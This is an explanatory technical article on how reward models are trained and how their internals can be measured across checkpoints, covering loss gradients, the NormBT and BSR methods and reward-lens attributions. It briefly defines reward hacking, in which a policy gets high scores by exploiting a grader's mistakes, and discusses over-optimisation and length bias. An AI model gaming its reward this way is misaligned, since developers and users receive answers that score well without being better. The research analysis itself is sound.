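# How reward models change inside during training, and how this is measured

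## What is a reward model, and what can be recorded while it trains?

A reward model, also called a grader, is a language model that developers have adapted to output a score instead of text. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number that represents how good the answer is. Developers use these scores to train other language models, mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They used RLHF to train the original ChatGPT and have commonly used it to build chat assistants since.

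A reward model is itself trained before it is put to use. By the end of training, it consistently scores some kinds of answer higher than others, and a reward model's "preference" means only this tendency. Some preferences match what the people who labelled the training data wanted, while others are biases, such as scoring longer answers higher regardless of their content. Researchers who save copies of the reward model during training can look for when each preference appeared and what changed inside the network around then, though few have done so yet.

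### The grader's place in training

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the method in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons, in which people see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they train the instruction-following model, now called the policy, to get high scores from the reward model. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a frozen copy made before this step. In classical reinforcement learning the environment supplies the reward, such as points in a video game, but here the reward comes from a learned function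 that makes errors.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the ideal end point of this process. The policy's new probability for an answer is its old probability multiplied by exp(β × score), rescaled so that all probabilities sum to one. Here β sets the weight of the scores against the penalty. If the grader scores one answer a point higher than another, the odds of the first over the second are multiplied by e^β. Any consistent preference in the grader therefore shifts what the policy writes, whether or not a human labeller would have endorsed that preference.

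*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes chat models in commercial production. The developers started their reward models from Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, and used the scores of one of them to guide reinforcement learning. For evaluation, they added another model that reads two answers together and picks the better one, partly to guard against reward hacking, in which a policy gets high scores by exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

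### How a language model becomes a grader

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of activations, called the hidden state, for each token. In an ordinary language model, a final matrix converts the last layer's hidden state into one value for every entry in the vocabulary, and the model uses these values to predict the next token.

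To make a grader, developers take a model that has already been through this pretraining and replace the vocabulary output with a reward head, a linear layer with a single output. If x is the prompt, y the answer and h the final-layer hidden state at the last token, the score is

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

where w is the head's weight vector and b a constant. The last token is the natural place to read from, because a model that works from left to right has only taken in the whole answer by then. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) follows this recipe with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a 72-billion-parameter model, as the starting point.

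The head adds very few parameters to the language model. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for looking inside reward models, gives the dimensions of one open reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2. That model has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so its head has 4,096 weights and a constant, out of about eight billion parameters. Everything below the head starts with the language model's weights. Training may then adjust all of those weights or, as in the experiments of Christian and colleagues, only a set of small matrices added to them, a method known as low-rank adaptation.

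### The training loss

The training data consist of preference pairs. Each pair holds two answers to one prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. The margin m is the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one. The usual loss comes from a statistical model of comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, under which the probability that a judge prefers the chosen answer is the sigmoid of the margin:

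P(chosen preferred) = σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

loss = −log σ(m)

If the grader gives the chosen answer 1.2 and the rejected answer 0.4, the margin is 0.8, the predicted probability is about 0.69 and the loss is about 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the margin would be −0.8, the probability about 0.31 and the loss about 1.17. When the two scores are equal, the margin is zero and the loss is about 0.69.

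The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Adding five points to every answer's score would leave the loss unchanged, and so would adding a different constant for each prompt, because both answers in a pair share a prompt. A rise in the average score during training is therefore no evidence that the grader's preferences changed, and comparisons between copies of a grader have to use margins or rankings. The loss also doesn't depend on why the grader prefers an answer. *DynaCF* (2026) points out that when a superficial property happens to go with the chosen label, a grader can lower its loss by relying on that property.

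### Steps, epochs and checkpoints

At each training step, the program computes the average loss on a batch of pairs and the gradient of that loss (how it changes with each parameter), then updates the parameters once to reduce the loss. An epoch is one pass through all the pairs. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters at a given step.

Christian and colleagues trained graders on about 77,000 pairs for two epochs in batches of 16, or 9,578 steps, and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They have published the checkpoints, so other researchers can make new measurements on the same runs. Most runs are shorter. Lambert describes a single epoch as the most common practice, because graders overfit when they train on the same pairs again. *Nemotron-Cascade* tested longer schedules and reports the best results from one epoch with batches of 256. At that batch size, 77,000 pairs make only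 about 300 steps, so a program that saved every 1,000 steps would save only the final model. When runs differ in batch size, the number of pairs processed is a better measure of training progress than the number of steps.

### Graders that write before they score

Some newer reward models write a judgement before giving a score. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes one that writes out its reasoning about an answer and is then asked a question such as "Is this response good?". The score is the probability it assigns to "Yes". Other designs put two answers into one prompt and have the model pick the better one. Because the model samples its reasoning, the same answer can get a different score each time, and the probability that one answer is preferred to another becomes an average over all the reasoning the model could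 have written.

A grader of this kind keeps its vocabulary output and has no reward head, so there is no single vector w to measure its hidden states against. Most existing measurements come from scalar reward models, which have a reward head and output one number per answer. From here on, "reward model" means a scalar reward model.

### Four things to save at each checkpoint

The easiest record to collect is a set of scores. Researchers fix a collection of inputs, called a probe set, and score it again at every checkpoint. Christian and colleagues used prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in the reward model's vocabulary as the answer. They then followed the ranks of words that psychologists have coded as expressing agency (freedom, success, ability) or communion (love, family, friendship). Ranks don't depend on the arbitrary constant in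 the scores. Reward models normally score paragraphs rather than one-word answers, but Christian and colleagues cite earlier work in which longer answers gave the same qualitative pattern. Scores also don't show which part of the network caused a change.

An attribution divides the score among the network's parts. Each layer contains an attention sublayer, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. Both add their outputs to a running total, which becomes the final hidden state. Leaving aside a normalisation step at the end, the score is then a sum with one term for each sublayer, w · (that sublayer's output). On one pair from a test of helpfulness, Nadaf found that the last MLP of the Skywork grader contributed 5.60 reward units and the two before it 1.90 and 0.91. Nadaf also used activation patching on this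 pair, which replaces one component's activations with those from the other answer and measures how much the score changes. The first layer's MLP had the largest effect, 30.31, and the late MLPs had almost none. This single pair shows that the components that contribute most to a score directly need not be the ones it depends on most, so attributions need to be checked with patching before they are interpreted causally. Nadaf also applies w to the hidden states of earlier layers, a technique called the reward lens.

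Features offer a finer division. A feature is a direction in activation space that tends to respond to one recognisable property of the text, and the usual instrument for finding features is a sparse autoencoder. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, define it as a pair of functions. An encoder turns a hidden state into a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the hidden state from that list:

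h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The vectors d form a large learned dictionary, and the few non-zero numbers f measure how strongly each entry is present. In the standard version, training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the f values, and this penalty pushes most of them to zero. People or automated tools then name an entry by examining the texts on which it is most active.

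In a grader, each feature adds f × (w · d) to the score. The factor w · d is the amount the score changes per unit of f, and it can be computed without any new text. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds such an autoencoder into the grader, so that each score can be traced to a small number of features. Suppose, hypothetically, that one of them responds to bulleted lists. If w · d for that feature were near zero at the first checkpoint and clearly positive at the fourth, the grader would have begun to reward lists somewhere in between. An autoencoder fitted at one checkpoint works less well at another, so following a feature through a run requires methods for matching it across checkpoints.

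The last kind of record is the geometry of the hidden states, meaning the angles and distances between them and other directions of interest. A common measure is the cosine, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Nadaf derived a direction for verbosity by contrasting the hidden states of paired texts, and did the same for agreement, hedging and three other qualities. In the Skywork grader, the cosine with w was 0.323 for verbosity and 0.340 for agreement, and adding the agreement direction to the hidden state raised the score by about one unit for each unit added. In ArmoRM, a grader that combines 19 separate objectives, no cosine exceeded 0.08. Both models had finished training, but repeating the calculation at ten checkpoints would show how the cosines change during training.

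### Why a finished grader is not enough

The verbosity figure of 0.323 could have arisen in several ways, each with a different remedy. Pretraining may have left a strong verbosity direction in the hidden states, and the new head may have aligned with it almost at once. In that case, the remedy would be a different starting model. The grader may instead have learned the association early in the run, because length was an easy guide to the labels, and the remedy would be different data. Or it may have learned the association late, from a minority of pairs that only affected training once it had fit the easy ones, in which case stopping earlier might help.

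Christian and colleagues found that graders built on Llama, a family of models from Meta, ranked agency words higher than graders built on Google's Gemma, even with identical preference data and settings. The finished models alone could not show whether this difference arose during preference training or existed before it. In the run they plotted, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four checkpoints and then stayed roughly the same, so training had reduced a difference that was already there. Each grader had processed 16,000 pairs by the first saved checkpoint, so the checkpoints don't show what happened before then. However, Christian and colleagues also found the same leaning in the language models before any preference training.

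Other neural networks have the same problem. Barez and colleagues write that most interpretability research treats a trained model as static, and they cite Naomi Saphra's argument that analyzing only the final checkpoint risks misjudging what a structure is for or where it came from. There are examples in ordinary language models and small experimental networks. In some synthetic tasks, the ability to learn from examples in the prompt appeared and later vanished while the loss was still falling, so studying only the final network would have missed it. In other cases, the components that carried out a computation changed while the computation stayed the same.

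The survey distinguishes two reasons for studying checkpoints. The first is to explain how mechanisms form, change, settle or disappear during training. The second is to use the course of training for other purposes, such as deciding between rival explanations of a finished model, predicting a failure or choosing when to intervene. The tracking by Christian and colleagues fits the first. *DynaCF* is closer to the second. During training, it alters superficial features of the chosen answers, measures how much the current grader's margins move, and gives less weight to the pairs that are sensitive to these changes.

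Both of these works track scores. Studies that track a reward model's attributions, features or geometry during its training are much harder to find. Nadaf calls mechanistic evaluation of reward models "almost non-existent" even for finished ones, and only proposes running the library's tests at intervals during training. *SAFER* (2025), which applies sparse autoencoders to reward models, notes that earlier work with sparse autoencoders dealt mostly with text generation. Much of the evidence on what happens inside a reward model therefore comes from finished reward models, from comparisons before and after training, and from checkpoints of ordinary language models. The checkpoint evidence needs the most caution, because language model pretraining uses a different loss and runs far longer.

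## What does the training loss do to the model's representations?

The Bradley-Terry loss determines how strongly each preference pair changes the reward model at each step, so researchers can derive some of what should happen inside the model before examining any checkpoints. Two papers have done this and also tracked hidden states during training. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Distance Distracts* that the loss gives too much weight to pairs whose two answers have very different hidden states. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* that the loss spreads out the hidden states in a way that makes the reward model unreliable on new text.

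### The gradient from one pair

The gradient has one entry per parameter, and its length, called its norm, measures how hard a pair pulls on the parameters. Let h_c and h_r be the final hidden states of the chosen and the rejected answer. The constant b cancels in the margin, which leaves

m = w · (h_c − h_r)

The loss, −log σ(m), depends on the parameters only through m. The chain rule therefore splits its gradient into two factors:

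gradient of the loss = −(1 − σ(m)) × gradient of m

The factor 1 − σ(m) is the prediction error, the probability the grader assigns to the wrong ordering. It is close to 0 for a pair the grader ranks correctly by a wide margin, 0.5 for a tie, and close to 1 for a pair it ranks incorrectly by a wide margin. The gradient of m is the pair's sensitivity, or how much the margin changes when the parameters change.

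At the reward head the sensitivity is easy to find. The margin is linear in w, so its gradient with respect to w is simply h_c − h_r. If D = ‖h_c − h_r‖ is the distance between the two hidden states, the norm of the head's gradient is exactly

(1 − σ(m)) × D

A misranked pair with a margin of −1 and a distance of 2 has an error of 0.731, so its gradient norm is 1.46. A correctly ranked pair with a margin of +1 and a distance of 20 has an error of 0.269 and a gradient norm of 5.38. The correctly ranked pair's gradient on the head is therefore almost four times as large. Since the error cannot exceed 1, the near pair's gradient norm cannot exceed 2, however badly the grader misranks it. If the near pair's margin stays at −1, the far pair has the larger gradient until its margin reaches about 2.5.

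The difference is larger for the margins themselves. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, derive how one update on a pair changes the score of any other answer when the hidden states stay fixed. For an answer with hidden state h and a learning rate η, the change is

η × (1 − σ(m)) × h · (h_c − h_r)

For the pair's own two answers, this changes the margin by η(1 − σ(m))D², where D is the distance. In the example, one update raises the far pair's margin about 37 times as much as the near pair's.

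The formula also describes how training on one pair of answers changes the scores of others. Another answer's score rises if its hidden state is more aligned with the chosen answer's than with the rejected one's, regardless of its wording. Razin and colleagues trained graders to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement, using four handwritten answers of each kind. The graders then ranked paraphrases of those answers perfectly, even though the hidden states could change during training in this experiment.

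### Below the head

For the layers beneath the head, which hold nearly all of the grader's parameters, the result is weaker. Let J_c and J_r be the matrices that describe how each hidden state changes with the lower layers' parameters. The gradient of the margin is then (J_c − J_r)ᵀw, which doesn't contain D. Xie and colleagues bring the distance in through a smoothness assumption, ‖J_c − J_r‖ ≤ L × D for some constant L. In words, answers with similar hidden states respond similarly to changes in the parameters. Combining both parts gives

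gradient norm ≤ (1 − σ(m)) × k × D, with k = √(1 + L²‖w‖²)

This is an upper bound. If the assumption holds, near pairs can't produce large gradients, but far pairs can still produce small ones. The assumption can also fail, since two different texts might produce almost the same final hidden state through different computations in earlier layers.

A derivation by Hong and colleagues helps explain why distance might matter below the head. They take the gradient with respect to the hidden states and show that gradient descent pushes the chosen answer's hidden state along w and the rejected answer's in the opposite direction, each with strength (1 − σ(m)) × ‖w‖. These pushes don't depend on distance, but the network has to produce both movements with one set of parameters. If the two answers are almost identical, a parameter change that moves one hidden state along w moves the other the same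 way, so the two pushes mostly cancel. They cancel less when the answers are very different.

### Measurements of the distance effect

The bound does not establish a distance effect in the lower layers, so the evidence for one there is empirical. Xie and colleagues compared the distance D with the full sensitivity, which is the norm of the margin's gradient. The correlation was 0.928 for gemma-2b-it, a two-billion-parameter chat model. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it was 0.682 at the start of reward training and 0.932 after some training. Distance therefore tracked sensitivity less closely for the Llama model early in the run, when it would be most useful for tracking.

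They also sorted pairs into bins with nearly equal prediction error. Within each bin, gradient norms rose with distance. This is good evidence that the relationship permitted by the bound holds in practice.

A further comparison used RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs in four categories: Chat, Chat-Hard, Safety and Reasoning. Reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the weakest gradients. This is plausible because the two answers in a Reasoning pair can be nearly identical. In one pair, both answers are programs for finding a number's largest prime factor, and they differ only in that the correct program checks whether the candidate factor is prime, while the faulty one checks the original number. In a typical Safety pair, one answer refuses a harmful request and the other complies, so the texts have little in common. The category comparison is weaker evidence than the bins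 because it doesn't hold prediction error equal.

Xie and colleagues recorded the distribution of the distances over whole training runs and found that the mean shifted substantially while the spread stayed wide. They saw this on both of their training sets and with every variant of the loss they tried. A ranking of pairs by distance at the first step may therefore no longer hold later in the run.

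Xie and colleagues note that some pairs separated by a small distance are near-duplicates with an arbitrary label, and that a weak update is right for them. The loss treats these pairs the same way as pairs with a single decisive error. Whether giving larger updates to far pairs does harm depends on how many near pairs have useful labels.

### NormBT as a test of the explanation

If distance holds back the learning of subtle pairs, removing it from the update should help most on those pairs. Xie and colleagues built a modified loss, NormBT, that multiplies each pair's loss by

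weight = (running average distance) / D

The training program treats this weight as a constant when it computes the gradient. A pair at half the average distance gets a weight of 2, and a pair at twice the average gets a weight of 0.5. With an average distance of 10, the gradient norms in the earlier example change from 1.46 and 5.38 to 7.31 and 2.69, so the misranked pair now has the larger gradient. The running average tracks changes in the distances during training and keeps the overall size of the updates steady.

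They trained graders from two starting models on two datasets of 80,000 pairs each, for one epoch in batches of 256. The table gives RewardBench accuracy, the percentage of pairs in which the grader scores the chosen answer higher.

| Starting model | Training data | Reasoning: ordinary loss | Reasoning: NormBT | Average: ordinary loss | Average: NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2b-it | Unified-Feedback | 75.41 | 80.71 | 72.25 | 73.57 |
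| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Unified-Feedback | 71.70 | 76.93 | 74.70 | 76.96 |
| gemma-2b-it | Skywork | 77.46 | 80.71 | 78.63 | 80.12 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Skywork | 67.05 | 74.60 | 80.31 | 81.48 |

(The published average for the second row's ordinary loss is 75.24, but the four category scores average 74.70.)

The Reasoning gains average 5.3 points. In a repeat with five random seeds on 40,000 pairs, the gain was 5.16 points (±2.13), and no other category changed by more than about half a point. NormBT graders were also better at picking the best of up to 402 sampled answers, as judged by a larger reward model.

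Two further results fit the distance explanation closely. First, among RewardBench pairs where the two Gemma graders disagreed, NormBT's extra correct answers were concentrated at small distances. Second, the version that worked used the straight-line distance between last-token hidden states, which is the distance in the formula for the head's gradient. Using cosine similarity instead left the Reasoning score at 75.37, and using hidden states averaged over all tokens lowered it to 70.97.

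Other results suggest that something else contributed to the gains. Gradient clipping, which limits the size of the whole batch's update and ignores the distances of individual pairs, raised Reasoning to 77.96, about half of NormBT's improvement. NormBT without the running average scored 65.04, ten points below the ordinary loss. If that version used the plain weight 1/D, it weighted the pairs in a batch in the same proportions as full NormBT and differed only in overall step size. Step size would then have made a difference of more than 15 points, about three times the gain credited to NormBT. But Xie and colleagues tuned the learning rate for the ordinary loss, so a badly tuned baseline is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

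Another limitation is that these runs used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, in which step size scales with gradient size. Many language model runs use AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step according to its recent gradients. Far pairs would still outweigh near ones within a batch under AdamW, but the benefit of NormBT could be larger or smaller.

The effect of distance is also hard to separate from that of subject matter, because the Reasoning pairs are the near pairs in RewardBench. NormBT may work mainly by giving more weight to code and mathematics. Chat-Hard, which also contains difficult comparisons, changed by less than 0.6 points in all four settings. On RM-Bench, which tests subtle differences, accuracy on hard pairs rose from 29.49 to 32.46 and mathematics improved by nearly two points, but code stayed at about 50. A useful control would be to give every pair in a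 category the average extra weight that NormBT gives that category, regardless of the pair's distance. The link between distance and gradient size is well supported, but without this control, the claim that it explains why reward models do poorly on reasoning is only plausible.

### How hidden states spread out

Hong and colleagues start from the same loss but ask what happens to the hidden states over a whole run. They write the score as

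r = ‖w‖ × ‖h‖ × cos ψ

where ψ is the angle between w and the hidden state. The loss keeps falling as the margins of correctly ranked pairs grow. A margin can grow because w gets longer, because the two hidden states move apart, or because the difference between them turns towards w.

They trained graders from four Llama and Qwen models with four seeds each, and the norm of w ended close to its starting value of 1. Growth in the margins must therefore have come mostly from the hidden states. They attribute the stable norm to the head's gradient, which is small throughout because distances are small at the start and errors are small later. The training settings may also have contributed, since 51,200 pairs in batches of 128 make only 400 steps and the learning rates were at most 5 × 10⁻⁶. The direction of w could still have changed, and a tracker would have to record that separately.

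The distance between chosen and rejected hidden states was tracked directly while Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B were trained as reward models for one epoch. Its average and spread both grew, and a tail of pairs with very large distances developed.

However, their main claim is about the norms of individual hidden states, which they did not track during training. They compared norms only between finished graders, one trained with the ordinary loss and one with an added penalty. Distances can grow without any change in norms, because two hidden states of equal length can move far apart by rotating.

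The added penalty is batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, or BSR. It takes the average score of all the answers in a batch, squares it and adds it to the loss with a small weight λ:

loss = Bradley-Terry loss + λ × (average score in the batch)²

Reward models trained with BSR ended up with less spread-out norms than those trained without it, and the range of their norms was more consistent between familiar and unfamiliar text.

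Hong and colleagues' explanation for this doesn't match their definition of BSR. They write that BSR penalises answers with extreme scores, and they print a gradient proportional to each answer's own score. That is the gradient of a different penalty, the average of the squared scores. The gradient of BSR as defined is proportional to the batch average and is the same for every answer in the batch. A batch with scores of 10 and −10 incurs no penalty, while a batch with two scores of 1 does. As defined, BSR mainly removes the arbitrary constant that the Bradley-Terry loss leaves free. Either the definition is misprinted or something else reduced the spread.

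### Is norm spread the main source of over-optimisation?

Hong and colleagues state in their abstract that excessive spread of hidden-state norms is "the main source of over-optimization", by which they mean that a grader keeps improving on its training data and similar pairs while it stalls or gets worse on other text. To test this, they used the preferences of ArmoRM, the multi-objective grader, as the true labels for all the pairs. They tested the new graders on familiar prompts, on new prompts, on answers from language models that had contributed nothing to the training data, and on answers from such models to new prompts.

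On familiar prompts and answer-writers, BSR and the ordinary loss differed by at most half a percentage point. The test on new material used Kendall's τ, which measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 when they are identical to −1 when one reverses the other.

| Starting model | Ordinary loss: new prompts | Ordinary loss: both new | Drop | BSR: new prompts | BSR: both new | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
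| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.616 | 0.507 | 0.109 | 0.620 | 0.521 | 0.099 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.684 | 0.557 | 0.127 | 0.685 | 0.557 | 0.128 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.679 | 0.609 | 0.070 | 0.702 | 0.631 | 0.071 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.705 | 0.587 | 0.118 | 0.720 | 0.611 | 0.110 |

BSR did better in every row, with larger gains for the 3B models. But the drop caused by unfamiliar answer-writers was almost the same with BSR as without it. If norm spread were the main reason graders fail on unfamiliar answers, reducing it should have made that drop much smaller.

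The norms also look too similar to affect the scores that much. The chart for the Llama-3.2-3B graders runs from 90.75 to 92.75, and the one for Qwen2.5-3B from 174 to 186. If these ranges contain most of the answers, norm differences can change a Llama grader's score by only about 2 percent and a Qwen grader's by about 7 percent. Most of the variation in scores would have to come from the angle ψ.

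Hong and colleagues tried three other losses. The first rewards large positive and negative scores in addition to the margin, so they expected it to increase norm spread and do worse. It did worse than the ordinary loss everywhere, including on familiar material, which suggests a generally poorer objective rather than over-optimisation specifically. The second stops increasing the margin beyond a fixed limit. On entirely new material, it did better than the ordinary loss for two starting models and worse for two. The third divides the margin by the size of the pair's scores, so that magnitude can't lower the loss. It should have done well if magnitude were the problem, but it came last in almost every test. That result isn't decisive, because this loss can never fall below about 0.22 and may train poorly for other reasons. They do not report norm spread for any of the three losses.

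At a larger scale, they trained Llama-3.1-8B graders on the Skywork data with three values of λ. From the smallest λ to the largest, accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs rose from 47.9 to 55.7, and accuracy on its easy pairs fell from 87.4 to 81.9. BSR changed which pairs the graders got right, but their overall score stayed at about 70.

They also computed effective rank, roughly the number of directions the hidden states spread across. For the ordinary grader it was 23.3 on training data and 33.8 on RM-Bench, and for the BSR grader it was about 33.5 on both. This suggests that ordinary training made the training examples' hidden states spread across fewer directions. But the ordinary grader was the published Skywork model, so other differences in training could also explain the gap.

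Independent tests of BSR have not found a benefit. Xie and colleagues tried it with gemma-2b-it and got an average of 72.23 on RewardBench, compared with 72.25 for the ordinary loss. *BaseReward* (2025), a paper on a reward model for images and text, tested a related penalty that centres the two scores of each pair on zero, and left it out of the final recipe. Norm spread may contribute to over-optimisation, but these results don't support calling it the main source.

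### Policies trained on the regularised graders

BSR had clearer effects on the policies trained afterwards. Hong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy for five epochs with each of the two Qwen2.5-3B graders and scored the checkpoints with ArmoRM. With the ordinary grader, ArmoRM's scores levelled off in the second half of training even though the grader's own scores kept rising. ArmoRM's scores continued to improve with the BSR grader.

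A second experiment used the 8B graders and measured length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a policy's answers with those of a reference model. The win rate was 2.59 percent before reinforcement learning, 8.41 percent with the ordinary grader and 9.02 percent with BSR. The reported "7% increase" is relative and amounts to 0.61 percentage points. The two graders differed far more in answer length, which averaged 2,180 with the ordinary grader and 1,337 with BSR, down from 2,247 before training.

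The scale of the scores may explain part of this. In the training logs of the second experiment, the ordinary grader's scores span about six units and the BSR grader's about two. Both runs used the same penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Smaller score differences have less influence relative to that penalty, so the BSR policy was in effect more tightly restrained. Rescaling both graders' scores to the same spread before reinforcement learning would show how much of the benefit remains.

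### What a tracker should see

The gradient formula predicts that, among pairs with similar initial margins, those with larger distances should reach a clearly positive margin earlier in training. Neither Xie and colleagues nor Hong and colleagues report margins at each checkpoint, so this prediction is still untested in reward models.

Im and Li (2024), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, found related evidence in policies trained with direct preference optimisation, which uses preference pairs without a separate reward model. Before training Llama-2-7B to accept statements that fit a given persona and reject those that don't, they measured the distance between the average hidden states of the two groups of statements. The loss fell faster for personas whose groups were further apart. The result held when they trained only the output matrix and when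 they trained all parameters with AdamW, so it doesn't depend on the simpler optimiser that Xie and colleagues used.

Im and Li also show that when a policy learns several behaviours at once, the first update follows the average of their difference vectors, so a behaviour gains more if its difference vector is long and points the same way as the average. The same reasoning applies to the reward head. If a property separates chosen from rejected answers in many pairs, as length might, its gradients add up, whereas the gradients from distinctions particular to one pair point in different directions and partly cancel. The reward model should therefore first learn preferences that are both widely shared in the data and already well separated in the starting model's hidden states.

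Later in a run, far pairs should contribute less to the gradient, because their errors shrink towards zero as their margins grow. The remaining gradient comes from pairs that the grader still ranks wrongly or narrowly. Razin and colleagues show that, for fixed hidden states and data that a linear head can rank perfectly, w converges to the direction that maximises the smallest margin, but only in the limit of long training. That direction depends on the hardest pairs. A run of a few hundred steps may end while far pairs still dominate the gradient, in which case the distance effect would remain in the finished grader.

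The distance D between the chosen and rejected hidden states should grow on average and vary more across pairs, as Hong and colleagues observed in two models. Much of the growth should lie along w, the reward head's weight vector, because the loss pushes hidden states in that direction. Dividing each margin by ‖w‖ × D tests this, since it gives the cosine between w and the difference of the two hidden states. A rising cosine would mean that the hidden states are separating along w. If D grows while the cosine stays the same, the reward model is only enlarging differences that it already scored, and its margins need rescaling before comparison across checkpoints.

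The predictions for norms are less certain. If Hong and colleagues are right, the spread of norms should widen during training and be greater on unfamiliar text than on familiar text. Recording ‖h‖ on a fixed probe set at every checkpoint, along with accuracy on answers from new writers, would show whether the spread widens before accuracy stalls. Comparing finished reward models can't show which happens first.

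## How can the sources of a reward be compared across checkpoints?

A growing margin shows that a preference has become stronger, but the growth could come from the reward head, the last few layers or much earlier layers. Nadaf's reward-lens library, described in a single-author preprint of April 2026, has tools for telling these sources apart within a single checkpoint. Nadaf tried them on two finished reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, but did not track a training run. Using the tools to compare checkpoints is harder because they measure almost everything against w, the reward head's weight vector, which also changes during training.

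### The margin at each layer

The reward lens applies the reward head to the hidden states of an earlier layer. For one preference pair and layer ℓ, let d_ℓ be the chosen answer's hidden state at its last token minus the rejected answer's. The lens gives

Δ_ℓ = w · d_ℓ

At the top layer, Δ_ℓ is the margin, apart from a normalisation step. Nadaf defines the crystallisation depth as the position of the first layer at which Δ_ℓ has the same sign as its final value and at least half its size. Depth runs from 0 at the bottom of the network to 1 at the top. Each row of the table gives the mean and standard deviation over 200 RewardBench pairs, or 95 for verbosity.

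| Quality tested | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 0.73 ± 0.26 |
| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 0.78 ± 0.22 |
| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 0.64 ± 0.34 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 0.68 ± 0.24 |

In Skywork, the preference reached half its final size at around layer 29 of 32. ArmoRM's values are lower and vary more, which Nadaf attributes to its 19 separate objectives. They may also reflect the library's use of the average of the 19 weight vectors as w, an approximation it needs because ArmoRM weights its objectives differently for each prompt and so has no single w.

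Even when the crystallisation depth is late, the network may have worked out which answer is better in an earlier layer. *Do Transformers use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) points out, about the same technique in language models, that reading a middle layer this way assumes the remaining layers add nothing. Barez and colleagues add that middle layers may organise information quite differently from the form the output layer uses. Layer 15 could therefore contain everything needed to rank two answers, but in a form that w can't pick up until later layers have converted it. The tuned lens corrects for this by fitting a separate linear map at each layer to predict the final output, but researchers would have to refit it at each checkpoint, so the maps would change too.

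The crystallisation depth is also unstable early in training. It depends on which layer first passes half the final margin, and when that margin is close to zero, small fluctuations determine which layer that is. When the margin is about zero, the library returns no depth. Saving the whole curve of Δ_ℓ at every checkpoint avoids these problems.

### Contributions from each attention and MLP sublayer

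Written out in full, the division of the score among the sublayers also has a term for the last token's initial embedding e. If A_ℓ and M_ℓ are the outputs of layer ℓ's two sublayers at that token, then

score = w · e + Σ (w · A_ℓ + w · M_ℓ) + b

A 32-layer model has 65 such terms besides the constant. The margin can be split in the same way by subtracting each of the rejected answer's terms from the corresponding term for the chosen answer.

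Nadaf counted how often each component was among the ten largest contributors. In both models, the last MLP was among them for at least 192 of the 200 pairs on each of helpfulness, safety and correctness. Skywork's second-to-last MLP was among them for at least 195. ArmoRM's other leading components varied more, and on safety they included an MLP less than halfway up the network. For Skywork, this result and the late crystallisation depth are not independent findings. Δ_ℓ is the sum of all contributions up to layer ℓ, so its curve has to rise late if the last MLPs contribute most of the margin.

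The sum is exact only if it includes the final normalisation. Models of the Llama type divide the final hidden state by its root-mean-square size σ and multiply each coordinate by a trained gain before the head reads it. If G is the matrix of gains, a component with output c contributes

w · Gc / σ

Since σ depends on all the components together, the terms add up only when σ is held at its value from the actual run. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), a study of a seven-billion-parameter language model, fixes σ this way, as does *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026). Nadaf writes that the contributions should match the model's score to floating-point precision, which requires σ and G, but Nadaf's formulas leave the normalisation out.

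Fixing σ makes the sum exact, but a component's contribution can still differ greatly from the effect of removing it. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compared the two for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, measuring the effect of removal by subtracting the head's output from the final hidden state and recomputing the normalisation. The contributions differed from the removal effects by 49 percent of the average effect (95% confidence interval 30 to 66). In a version of GPT-2 Small retrained to work without normalisation, the error was zero. These figures are for a small language model's word predictions, and the error in a reward model could be larger or smaller. Tracking contributions across checkpoints requires saving both σ and G. If hidden states grow during training, σ grows too, and a component whose output hasn't changed will appear to contribute less.

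### When the reward head changes too

Suppose the last MLP's contribution doubles between two checkpoints. Its output may have changed, or w may have turned towards what it was already producing. Nadaf's library doesn't separate the two, but the formula for the margin is enough to do so. Let d be the difference between the two answers' final hidden states after normalisation, so that m = w · d holds exactly, and let 0 and 1 mark the earlier and later checkpoint. Then

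m₁ − m₀ = (w₁ − w₀) · d₀ + w₀ · (d₁ − d₀) + (w₁ − w₀) · (d₁ − d₀)

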